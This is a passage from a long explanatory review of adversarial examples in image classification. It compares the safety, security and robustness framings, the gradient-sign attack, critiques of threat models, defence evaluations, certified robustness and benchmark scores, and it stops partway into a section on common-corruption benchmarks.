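# Robustness, security and safety: what machine-learning research calls defence against adversarial examples

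## What safety, security and robustness mean, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The model is often an image classifier, a program that gives a picture a label and a degree of confidence in that label. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to the neural network GoogLeNet, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

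A researcher who retrains the network so that it answers "panda" both times could describe the work as security, safety or robustness research. Goodfellow summed up such defences as security research in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a keynote at a security conference. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) has the most common of these labels in its title. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), by Goodfellow and five co-authors, uses all three words for the same problem. It calls adversarial examples an "aspect of security" and a "concrete problem in AI safety", and says that a defence aims to make models "more robust".

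Outside machine learning, safety, security and robustness mean different things. Engineers defined each word decades before machine-learning researchers began using it, and some funders, regulators and standards bodies still use those distinctions.

### The older engineering meanings

Rushby's *Critical System Properties* (1993) surveyed the separate traditions that had grown up around computer systems whose failure can have serious consequences. In his account, safety engineers try to prevent mishaps, which are unplanned events that cause death, injury, illness, loss of property or damage to the environment. The definition includes the word "unplanned" because safety engineers also work on weapons, which are designed to cause destruction. Safety is judged by harm outside the system, so a safe system can still work badly. Rushby borrows an example from a nuclear reactor, where a program compares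 gauge readings with their limits and shuts the reactor down if too many are over. A careful programmer has the program start by marking every gauge as over its limit and clear each one only after checking it. If the program stalls halfway, the reactor may shut down for no reason, which makes the plant unreliable but not unsafe.

Security had a narrower meaning in the same survey. People trust a secure system first to keep secrets, and then to protect information from improper alteration and stay available to those entitled to use it. The threat is a person, or a person's program, acting without authority. Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, writes that safety engineering traditionally leaves out malevolent behaviour, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet changed this.

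Rushby's survey has no chapter on robustness, and the closest idea comes from the tradition of dependability, a term Jean-Claude Laprie introduced to cover reliability, safety, security and several other properties. In that tradition, a failure is a departure from the service required of a system, and a fault is its underlying cause. Some faults come from the system's surroundings, such as electromagnetic disturbance, and a dependable system usually has to tolerate them. This tolerance is close to what machine-learning researchers mean by robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when its inputs or conditions change, regardless of who or what changes them.

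In practice, the distinction between safety and security is less clear. Rushby reports that the relationship between them "is much debated", and Spiekermann lists German (*Sicherheit*), Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish as languages that use a single word for both. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that the meanings varied considerably from one context to another. They thought this a serious problem for critical infrastructure, where people from many engineering disciplines must work on one system. An engineer who says "security" may be contrasting malicious with accidental causes, harm to the system with harm to its surroundings, or both. The SEMA framework separates these two contrasts, which speakers tend to merge.

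### Two definitions of an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who were studying what such networks learn. They expected a network that recognises objects well to be indifferent to tiny changes in a picture, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. To test this they took an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ labelled correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

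$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded on every network and image they tried. One network recognised a selection of photographs correctly, but labelled them all as ostriches after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

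This definition does not mention an attacker. It describes a small, non-random change that an optimisation procedure finds by maximising the model's error. The later definition in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) still requires a very slight modification, but adds that it must be "intended to cause" a misclassification.

The 2017 OpenAI post dropped the requirement that the change be small but kept the requirement of intent. It defined an adversarial example as any input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted this wording in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, while noting that the literature had no consistent definition. In their view, an input is an adversarial example because an adversary supplied it, and it need not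 be special in any other way. They chose this broad sense partly because they doubted that real attackers would use small changes.

The two definitions overlap a good deal, but each covers cases that the other leaves out. If a fraudster makes a picture from scratch that fools a classifier, it is an adversarial example only in the broad sense, because it is not a slightly changed version of an original that the classifier handled correctly. If a training program computes thousands of tiny worst-case changes for a model to learn from, the results are adversarial examples in the narrow sense, but they meet the broad definition only if the program, or the engineer who started it, counts as an attacker.

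### The worst change of a given size

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the error and looked for the smallest change that causes it. Most later work on defences turns the problem round, fixing the size of the change and looking for the worst error:

$$\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; J(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)$$

$J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\theta$ is the model's learned parameters, $x$ the input, $y$ the right label and $\eta$ the change to the input. The condition under the maximum limits the size of each entry of $\eta$ to $\epsilon$, so every pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction, and all of them may change at once. Adversarial robustness is robustness to the worst input in a stated set like this one.

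Goodfellow and colleagues solved the problem approximately, in a single step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ records, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The method adds $\epsilon$ to the pixels where brightening raises the loss and subtracts $\epsilon$ from those where it lowers it. This is how they altered the panda, with $\epsilon$ at 0.007. (Shown to the network by itself, the pattern of changes looks like nothing in particular; the network's best guess was "nematode", at 8.2%.)

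For a linear classifier with two classes, the one-step answer is exactly the worst change in the allowed set. For a deep network it is only an estimate, because the loss is not linear between $x$ and $x+\eta$. The "gibbon" picture is a very bad input for GoogLeNet, but nobody showed that it was the worst one available. In practice, the result of a worst-case test depends on the search used to find the worst input, and a better search can overturn it. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

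### Why a chosen change does more than noise

A change too small to see can reverse a model's confident answer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this happens because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, and in a linear model many tiny effects add up. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$ (no longer the pixel count), and each input can change by up to $\epsilon$, a well-chosen change can move the score by $\epsilon m n$.

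Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +1 or −1, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. For one set of inputs the total is 10, so it answers "yes" with a margin of 10. Each input may change by 0.01.

Someone who knows the weights lowers every input whose weight is +1 by 0.01 and raises every input whose weight is −1 by 0.01. Each change reduces the total by 0.01, so 10,000 of them reduce it by 100, from 10 to −90, and the answer flips. Changes of just over 0.001 would have been enough.

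If a coin decides the direction of each move, about half the moves push the total up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The shift has an average of zero and a variance of 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. Flipping the answer would take a shift ten standard deviations from the average, and the chance of that is below one in $10^{22}$.

| Change of 0.01 to each of 10,000 inputs | Typical shift in the score | Does it overcome a margin of 10? |
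|---|---|---|
| Direction chosen from the weights | 100 | Yes, every time |
| Direction chosen by coin toss | about 1 | Practically never |

Both changes are the same size by the measure in the formula, and someone who saw only how far each input had moved could not tell them apart. The ratio between their effects is the square root of the number of inputs, here 100, so it grows as inputs become more detailed. The chooser does not need to know the right direction for every input. A change that is in the right direction for slightly more than 55% of the inputs and the wrong direction for the rest already shifts the score by more than 10.

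Real networks are not linear, so the argument needs experimental evidence. Szegedy and colleagues provided some using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced their classifiers' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, left accuracy at 51%. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, still larger than the chosen changes, two of their small networks made no errors.

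Training on random noise does not prepare a model for changes chosen to fool it either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of digits in which every pixel was moved up or down at random by the full $\epsilon$. The network misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples made by their one-step method, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training. Training a somewhat larger network on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

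### Search without an enemy

The one-step method makes the same changes to an image whether a criminal, a student or an automatic training script runs it, and whatever the purpose. In part of their paper, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial examples to make a network better at reading ordinary digits, rather than to protect it from attack. Half of the training objective came from normal images and half from altered ones, and the error rate on unaltered test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training, it averaged 0.782%.

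A search can also turn up a model's errors when that isn't its purpose. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as one instance of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. For example, an engineering firm might train a model to predict a metal bracket's strength from its shape, then have a program try millions of shapes and keep the one with the highest predicted strength. Some shapes score well because they are strong, and others because the model overrates them. The more shapes the program tries, the more likely it is to choose an overrated one. Nobody at the firm wants a weak bracket, but the program picks the shape for its high score instead of drawing it from the firm's records of ordinary brackets, so the model's error rate on those records is a poor guide to its accuracy on the chosen shape.

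### Three ways of sorting failures

The meanings above give three different grounds for deciding what kind of failure a wrong answer is.

**By cause.** A failure belongs to security if somebody intended it and to safety if nobody did. Nuclear regulation works roughly this way. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) recount in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that negotiators and treaties dealt separately with nuclear safety (preventing accidents) and nuclear security (protecting against malicious people). Menon and Vidalis, of the University of Hertfordshire, point out that safety and cyber security in the United Kingdom have quite different regulators and methods of assessing risk. But the label depends on intent, which the people who must deal with the failure may never learn. Qi and colleagues also concede that there is a grey area when users feed a system harmful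 inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot.

A failure is a security failure if it harms the system itself and a safety failure if it harms the system's surroundings. Qi and colleagues classify adversarial examples under security because such inputs damage the integrity of the model's answers. They also describe a causal chain, based on a 1992 article by Burns and colleagues, in which an attacker first defeats some property of the system and the system's behaviour then harms people or property. The chain starts with a security failure and ends with a safety failure, so a single event can carry both labels. A paper may use only one label because it covers only one end of the chain.

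Another distinction is **how the input is chosen**, whether by some ordinary process or by a search for inputs on which the model does badly. The motive and the victim don't matter here. Goodfellow notes that most machine learning assumes all examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the error rate on fresh test examples is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. Rushby makes a similar point about conventional software. A program with a design fault always fails when a particular combination of circumstances arises, and engineers can speak of its failure *rate* only because such combinations turn up at random. Once a person or procedure can choose the circumstances, that rate no longer applies. Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens by accident one time in a million but that an attacker may be able to trigger every time. They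 contrast accidents with attackers, but the same reasoning applies to any search that can steer the input.

Researchers who sort in this third way usually distinguish adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which is robustness to changes nobody chose, such as noise, blur or bad weather. Neither term indicates whether the work is safety or security.

Four imagined failures show how far the three methods can come apart.

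| Failure | By cause | By what is protected | By how the input is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog hides a pedestrian from a car's camera | Safety | Safety | Ordinary conditions |
| A vandal throws mud at the camera, and the car hits a wall | Security | Security for the camera, safety for the passengers | Close to ordinary dirt; the vandal knows nothing about the model |
| An attacker computes a sticker that makes the car misread a sign | Security | Security for the model, safety for the passengers | Search for a bad input |
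| The bracket program settles on a shape that the model overrates, and the bracket snaps | Safety | Safety | Search, with the bad input as a by-product |

Sorted by cause, the mud belongs with the sticker, because someone meant harm in both cases. For an engineer choosing a test, the mud is more like the fog, because a set of dirty and misty photographs would test for both reasonably well but would be almost no use for the sticker. The bracket is an accident, like the fog, but a test on randomly drawn shapes could miss it for the same reason that random noise misses the change that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

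## Spam filters and altered stop signs: defences described as security

Two groups of researchers describe their work on adversarial examples as security research. The earlier group studied spam filters and malware detectors, which people were already trying to evade. The later group studied image classifiers, starting after Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a tiny alteration to a picture can change the label a classifier gives it. Both groups write about adversaries, attacks and defences, but the adversary in the earlier papers is usually someone with a known aim, such as getting an advertisement into an inbox. In the later papers it is usually an optimisation procedure, and researchers have argued since 2018 about whether any real attacker behaves that way.

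### Classifiers that already had enemies

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) trace research on inputs designed to fool a classifier to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, published nine years before Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example".

A spammer can use any email that gets their content past the filter. Some spammers put their text into image attachments, which they create from scratch to evade automatic detectors, so there is no harmless original that the image must resemble. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam detector by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling the words filters looked for and built a classifier to handle the misspellings. The classifier was useful because misspelling was a common trick at the time, although a determined spammer could still beat it and nobody had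 built a perfect one by 2018.

From 2006 onwards, Barreno and colleagues classified the possible attacks on learning systems. In an exploratory attack, the attacker looks for inputs that the finished model gets wrong, rather than tampering with the training data. They also distinguished spammers who want to get any message through from those who need a particular message to arrive, and they let attacker and defender each assign their own weight to every possible mistake. The weights matter in spam filtering because throwing away an important email does more harm than letting an advertisement in.

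Malware authors have even more freedom, because they can rewrite a program however they like as long as it still does its damage. Sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it. Companies that run statistical malware detectors often assume that a motivated attacker can fool the detectors, so they use them where attackers have little to gain from doing so, for example against known malware from unsophisticated authors, or to pass suspicious files to the right human expert.

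The two lines of work overlapped briefly in 2013, when Biggio and colleagues published a paper that Carlini and colleagues cite, along with one by Szegedy and colleagues, as a source of the idea of adversarial examples. After that they developed mostly separately, a point on which Gilmer and colleagues refer to a review by Biggio and Roli. Gilmer and colleagues criticise what they call the perturbation defence literature, meaning papers that aim to keep a model correct under small worst-case changes and give security as the reason. They exempt some of the research on spam, malware and network intrusion.

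### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues begin by arguing that anyone who claims to improve security should describe what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the model, which inputs the attacker can submit, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

Whether a defence works can depend on who moves first. A defender who moves after the attackers can collect samples of their work and train a model to recognise them, but one who moves first needs a model that withstands whatever attackers think of later. Several papers proposed detectors that spot altered images by their unusual statistics, without stating which order they assumed. Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors with attacks designed to evade them.

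On the question of which inputs an attacker can submit, the paper distinguishes five cases.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that no person could tell | None found | |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector | Viewers must be able to enjoy the match |
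| Any input that looks genuine | A banned visitor in disguise, with cameras and guards at the door | An obvious mask would alert the guards |
| Any input with a certain content or function | Spam and malware | The advertisement must be readable, or the program must run |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Only what the thief can physically make |

Viewers of the pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will tolerate odd cropping or a recording of someone's television screen. Real pirates do make changes this obvious.

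Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product, service or system in which the attacker would have to stay within the first row, making only invisible changes to a given input. Being hard to notice often helps an attacker, for example by providing deniability or delaying discovery. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start with a different input.

### The standard rules

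Most of the papers they surveyed nevertheless used a contest close to the first row. They inferred a common set of "standard rules" from well over fifty papers, many of which never stated their rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by up to a fixed amount $\epsilon$, usually measured by one of the norms introduced earlier. The attacker wins if the model then gives a wrong label. The standard and sometimes only measure of success is

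$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta_{\text{adv}})\neq y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input drawn from the data distribution $p$, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta_{\text{adv}}$ is the worst allowed change the search found. The bracket is 1 if the model $f$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the expression is the share of inputs the model gets wrong after the attack. Researchers call this share "adversarial robustness", although a lower value is better. Leaderboards usually report the share the model gets right.

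This measure is a poor guide to what people can see. Moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it counts as a large change under every norm in common use. Two altered pictures can also be the same distance from an original when one looks almost perfect and the other badly spoiled.

A model can also do well under the standard rules and fail badly outside them. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a defence by Madry and colleagues had withstood many attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues changed the background without limit, but left each digit and a margin of about two pixels around it untouched. The digits remained readable, and the model got none of them right. They also tried drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model. The median number of tries before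 the model made a mistake was six.

In an even simpler attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many perturbation defences make this attack easier because they make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore conclude that such a defence should count as making a system less secure unless its designers can show otherwise.

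Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a subsection of the same paper. He argued that ordinary test data does not represent the conditions of use when attackers are present, and that the number of errors matters less than how easily someone can find one, repeat it and use it against other models. He preferred to weight the two kinds of accuracy by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one such calculation, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was better than no defence only if attackers who kept to the stated rules supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

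### The stop sign

The papers that used the standard rules rarely discussed a real attack at length. The attack they mentioned most often was an altered stop sign. Someone subtly changes the sign, and a self-driving car fails to recognise it and crashes at the junction.

Gilmer and colleagues ask what a person with that aim would do. The sign stands in a public place, so the attacker can cover it with stickers or scratch it and doesn't need to make the change invisible. The best-known experiment on physical signs, by Evtimov and colleagues, used conspicuous alterations. Even those took more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of a different sign, or knocking it down. Knocking it down, which wind can also do, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

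The car's designers therefore have to deal with missing signs, and with signs the classifier misses through ordinary error, whether or not anyone is attacking. If a defence against invisible changes makes the car worse at reading normal signs, it is hard to call the car more secure.

A subtly altered sign might stay up for weeks, while a fallen one would probably be reported sooner. An attacker might therefore prefer a less noticeable change, but would not need an invisible one. Carlini and colleagues still list road signs among a possible attacker's targets, but add in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

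Other attack scenarios are no more convincing. If an altered cheque made a bank's machine read too large a sum, a teller who looked at the picture would reverse the deposit, and ordinary forgery might work better. A driver who wants to avoid speed cameras can cover the number plate in mud instead of using an adversarial example.

### Defences that failed under their own rules

Even in the artificial contest, many defences did worse than their inventors reported. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 such defences across three papers by Carlini and Wagner, one of them written with Athalye. That paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), tested nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and circumvented seven of them.

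The title refers to a fault that several defences shared. Most attacks follow the gradient to find inputs that fool the model, as the one-step method behind the panda example does. Some defences disturb the gradient so that this search fails, but the inputs still exist, and an attacker who finds a substitute for the gradient can reach them. A researcher who tries only the usual attacks will see them fail and may conclude that the model is robust.

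A defence sometimes scores better against an attacker who knows everything about the model than against one who knows nothing. The first attacker could always copy the second, so its search must have missed changes that would have fooled the model. But no simple check can show whether a search has found the worst change, because finding it exactly is in general NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as models grow.

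Defences continued to fail after 2018. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of work on evaluation, Talluri (2026) reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models in 2020 with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. In all but one case, they found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Purification defences, which use an image generator to clean a picture before it reaches the classifier, also failed in 2025 when Kassis and colleagues computed the defences' gradients correctly.

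### Reasons to study small changes anyway

Gilmer and colleagues suggested that researchers keep studying small changes but present the work as a contribution to machine learning. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the problem as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. The size limit also lets researchers test a model on a great many new pictures without asking anyone to label them, because a picture close enough to a labelled one must have the same label. Other researchers study small changes because they want models that generalise better or that resemble biological vision. An error that a search procedure finds is still an error, so it is worth removing if possible.

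By 2018, researchers had not found a solution that carried over as hoped. The best defences were trained directly on the measure, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of change. This makes the toy problem less useful for improving security, but researchers can still use it to learn how networks process images. Carlini (2021), who had broken many of the defences, told an audience that he did not care whether a defence was robust so long as "we learn something new".

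Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues give three motives for testing defences. The first is to stop real attackers. The second is to learn how badly a model could do when conditions are unpredictable but no one is attacking it. Suppose a system fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. If a powerful attacker can't make the system fail, it is unlikely to fail by chance. This motive applies an attacker's methods to accidents, a long-standing concern of safety engineers. The third is to measure the gap between machines and people, who are less easily fooled by small changes.

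Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence, whatever its motive, needs a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they argue that a claim that a model is "robust", with no limit on the attacker, is either impossible to test or trivially false, since such an attacker could replace the whole picture or rewrite the network. Stating a limit lets other people look for a counterexample. This helps to explain why papers that have nothing to do with crime read so much like security papers.

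They also defend the small-change test as a minimum. They concede that the limit on size does not match real threats, and that a model which passes may fail against a more realistic attacker. But they argue that a model which fails the test will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too, because an attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones.

The argument works best when the attacker controls the input directly, as with the pixels of an uploaded picture. A malware author controls the program but not the list of features that a detector computes from it, and Carlini and colleagues note that those features can be hard to work out. A slightly changed list may not match any working program. If passing the minimum test also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, a company whose attackers mostly guess could end up easier to attack after passing it.

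### How attackers behave

In 2022 researchers and practitioners met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany for a seminar on the security of machine learning. One speaker presented a survey that asked practitioners whether they secured their machine-learning systems, and they replied "Why do so?" People from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. Six of those interested in the question, including employees of Meta and Norton, looked for evidence, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports what they found.

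Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused harm, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing sites, web pages that imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. In a small set of the remainder, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers had used for decades.

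This evidence can miss successful attacks. The "gibbon" label in the earlier example was a confident mistake, and a phishing page that fooled the detector as thoroughly would not be among the uncertain cases. An incident database, too, contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The authors acknowledged this and answered the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their other two cases concern how attackers encounter a system and what an attack costs. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past all four layers and gets no immediate response, so they may never learn which attempt the model rejected. These conditions are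 very different from those of an attack on the model alone, with unlimited attempts and instant answers.

To study what attacks cost, Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, and by that measure the slower team did better, although a criminal paying for people's time might prefer the quicker one. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, three gave any cost in dollars.

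Other papers reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" cases and finds that in some of them the attackers were academics testing a working system without malice, which leaves it unclear who else would want to attack it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, and adds that outsiders can't normally see or query the model.

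Attackers who don't compute gradients may still search for a bad input, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that a real adversary might not use gradients, but assumes they would follow much the same procedure as the paper's own attack, trying random neighbouring changes and keeping the best. This takes more guesses than a search with gradients.

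Researchers disagree more sharply over how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a defence must hold even if its workings are public, and see no justification for testing a defence only against someone unaware of it. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A researcher who claims that no small change will fool a model has to test it against the best-informed attacker, because one counterexample refutes the claim. But a company with a limited budget may sensibly focus on the people attacking it now.

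### Certificates and what they guarantee

After attacks had broken many defences, some researchers turned to certified robustness. These methods prove, or establish with high probability, that no change to an input within a stated distance will alter the model's answer. A valid certificate rules out any later attack within that distance, which seems to be the kind of guarantee that security requires.

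Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. Unlike the critics of 2018, they regard adversarial examples as a serious and growing danger. They first object that a certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every picture the same label can earn a certificate for all of them. More seriously, an input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. Researchers in the laboratory know the true label and start from a clean picture, but a system in use has only the input it receives.

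How much this matters depends on the attacker. Suppose a model's answer for a picture is certified for all changes up to size 1. If the sender changed the original picture by less than 1, the original would have received the same answer, so the attack achieved nothing. If the sender changed it by more than 1, the attack may have succeeded, and the certificate would not reveal this. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers who stay within the limit. Seven years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had asked whether attackers have any reason to do so.

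The second objection concerns how the limit measures distance. In a picture with 10,000 pixel values, changing every value by 0.01 produces a change of Euclidean length 1, because $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. A certificate for changes of length up to 1 therefore does not cover an attack that alters every value by slightly more than 0.01, although the change may be invisible. It usually does not cover turning or shifting the picture either.

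Certificates can even help an attacker. Someone who can see the certified distance for an input knows to search for adversarial examples only beyond that distance. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Their last objection is that words like "certified" and "guarantee" may persuade the people who buy or run such systems to drop other precautions, and the result could be "more security theater than actual security". The authors consider the reply that partial protection is better than none and that the methods are still meant for specialists. They accept the first point, but argue that false confidence could cancel the benefit. They cite no case in which this has happened, so this warning is more speculative than their points about what a certificate covers.

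### Scores in 2026

Researchers still compare image classifiers under the standard rules. The main public leaderboard is RobustBench, which scores each model with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 defended models from four RobustBench rankings with undefended ones. Three of the rankings let the attacker change every pixel value by a few steps out of 255. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and the ImageNet test has 1,000 classes.

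| Test and largest change per pixel value | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best undefended model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Part of the difference between the last two columns comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel matched each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The loss has shrunk. Defended ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56% on unaltered pictures, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%. These are the best results listed on the leaderboard, but its newest model dates from 2024, so someone may have done better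 since.

The scores also still depend on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One model from 2024 was 48.4% accurate against a common gradient attack and 42.4% accurate against AutoAttack. Each score also applies to only one kind of change. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Against the attack that reduced its accuracy most, each model was less accurate than random guessing.

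Average accuracy over many pictures can be too reassuring to someone worried about attackers, who need only one success. If an attacker gets five tries with randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, and the tries are assumed to be independent, the chance of at least one error can be calculated from the accuracies above.

| Attacker's method | Most robust model | Best undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| Submit five unaltered pictures | 70% | 38% |
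| Submit five pictures with the worst small change found | 91% | Close to 100% |

The last entry assumes that an undefended model nearly always fails under this attack, as the networks tested by Szegedy and colleagues did. The defence slightly lowers the chances of an attacker who makes small changes, but considerably raises the chances of one who alters nothing, as in the test set attack.

Goodfellow's way of weighing errors on unattacked and attacked pictures is more favourable to the defence. If the undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, the defended ImageNet model makes fewer errors overall once attackers supply more than about 16% of the pictures. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is about 7%. A spam filter may well face attackers that often, but the calculation covers only attackers who change each pixel by at most a few steps, and spammers are not limited in that way.

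## Blur, noise and hard photographs: robustness without an attacker

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand changes that a search algorithm has selected to make them fail. In speech recognition, "robust" usually describes a system that copes with street noise, background chatter and wind, which nobody has selected to fool it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, explain that speech researchers concentrate on these sounds because they are always present and still cause errors.

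In image research, so many papers dealt with adversarial examples that, as Hendrycks and Dietterich observed, "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" had become interchangeable. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) made the same complaint. Papers on blur and bad weather also used the word "robustness", and its meaning has not narrowed since. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses in computer vision alone, including accuracy on ordinary test pictures, performance in a new domain, tolerance of natural corruption and resistance to attack.

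### Fifteen ways to spoil a photograph

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard test for changes that nobody chose. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet and wrote programs that spoil them in 15 ways:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

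Each corruption comes in five severities, so the resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, has 75 versions of every picture. Researchers are not supposed to train a model on these corruptions before testing it, because the aim is to measure how it handles changes that were not in its training data.

The quantity they wanted to estimate is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

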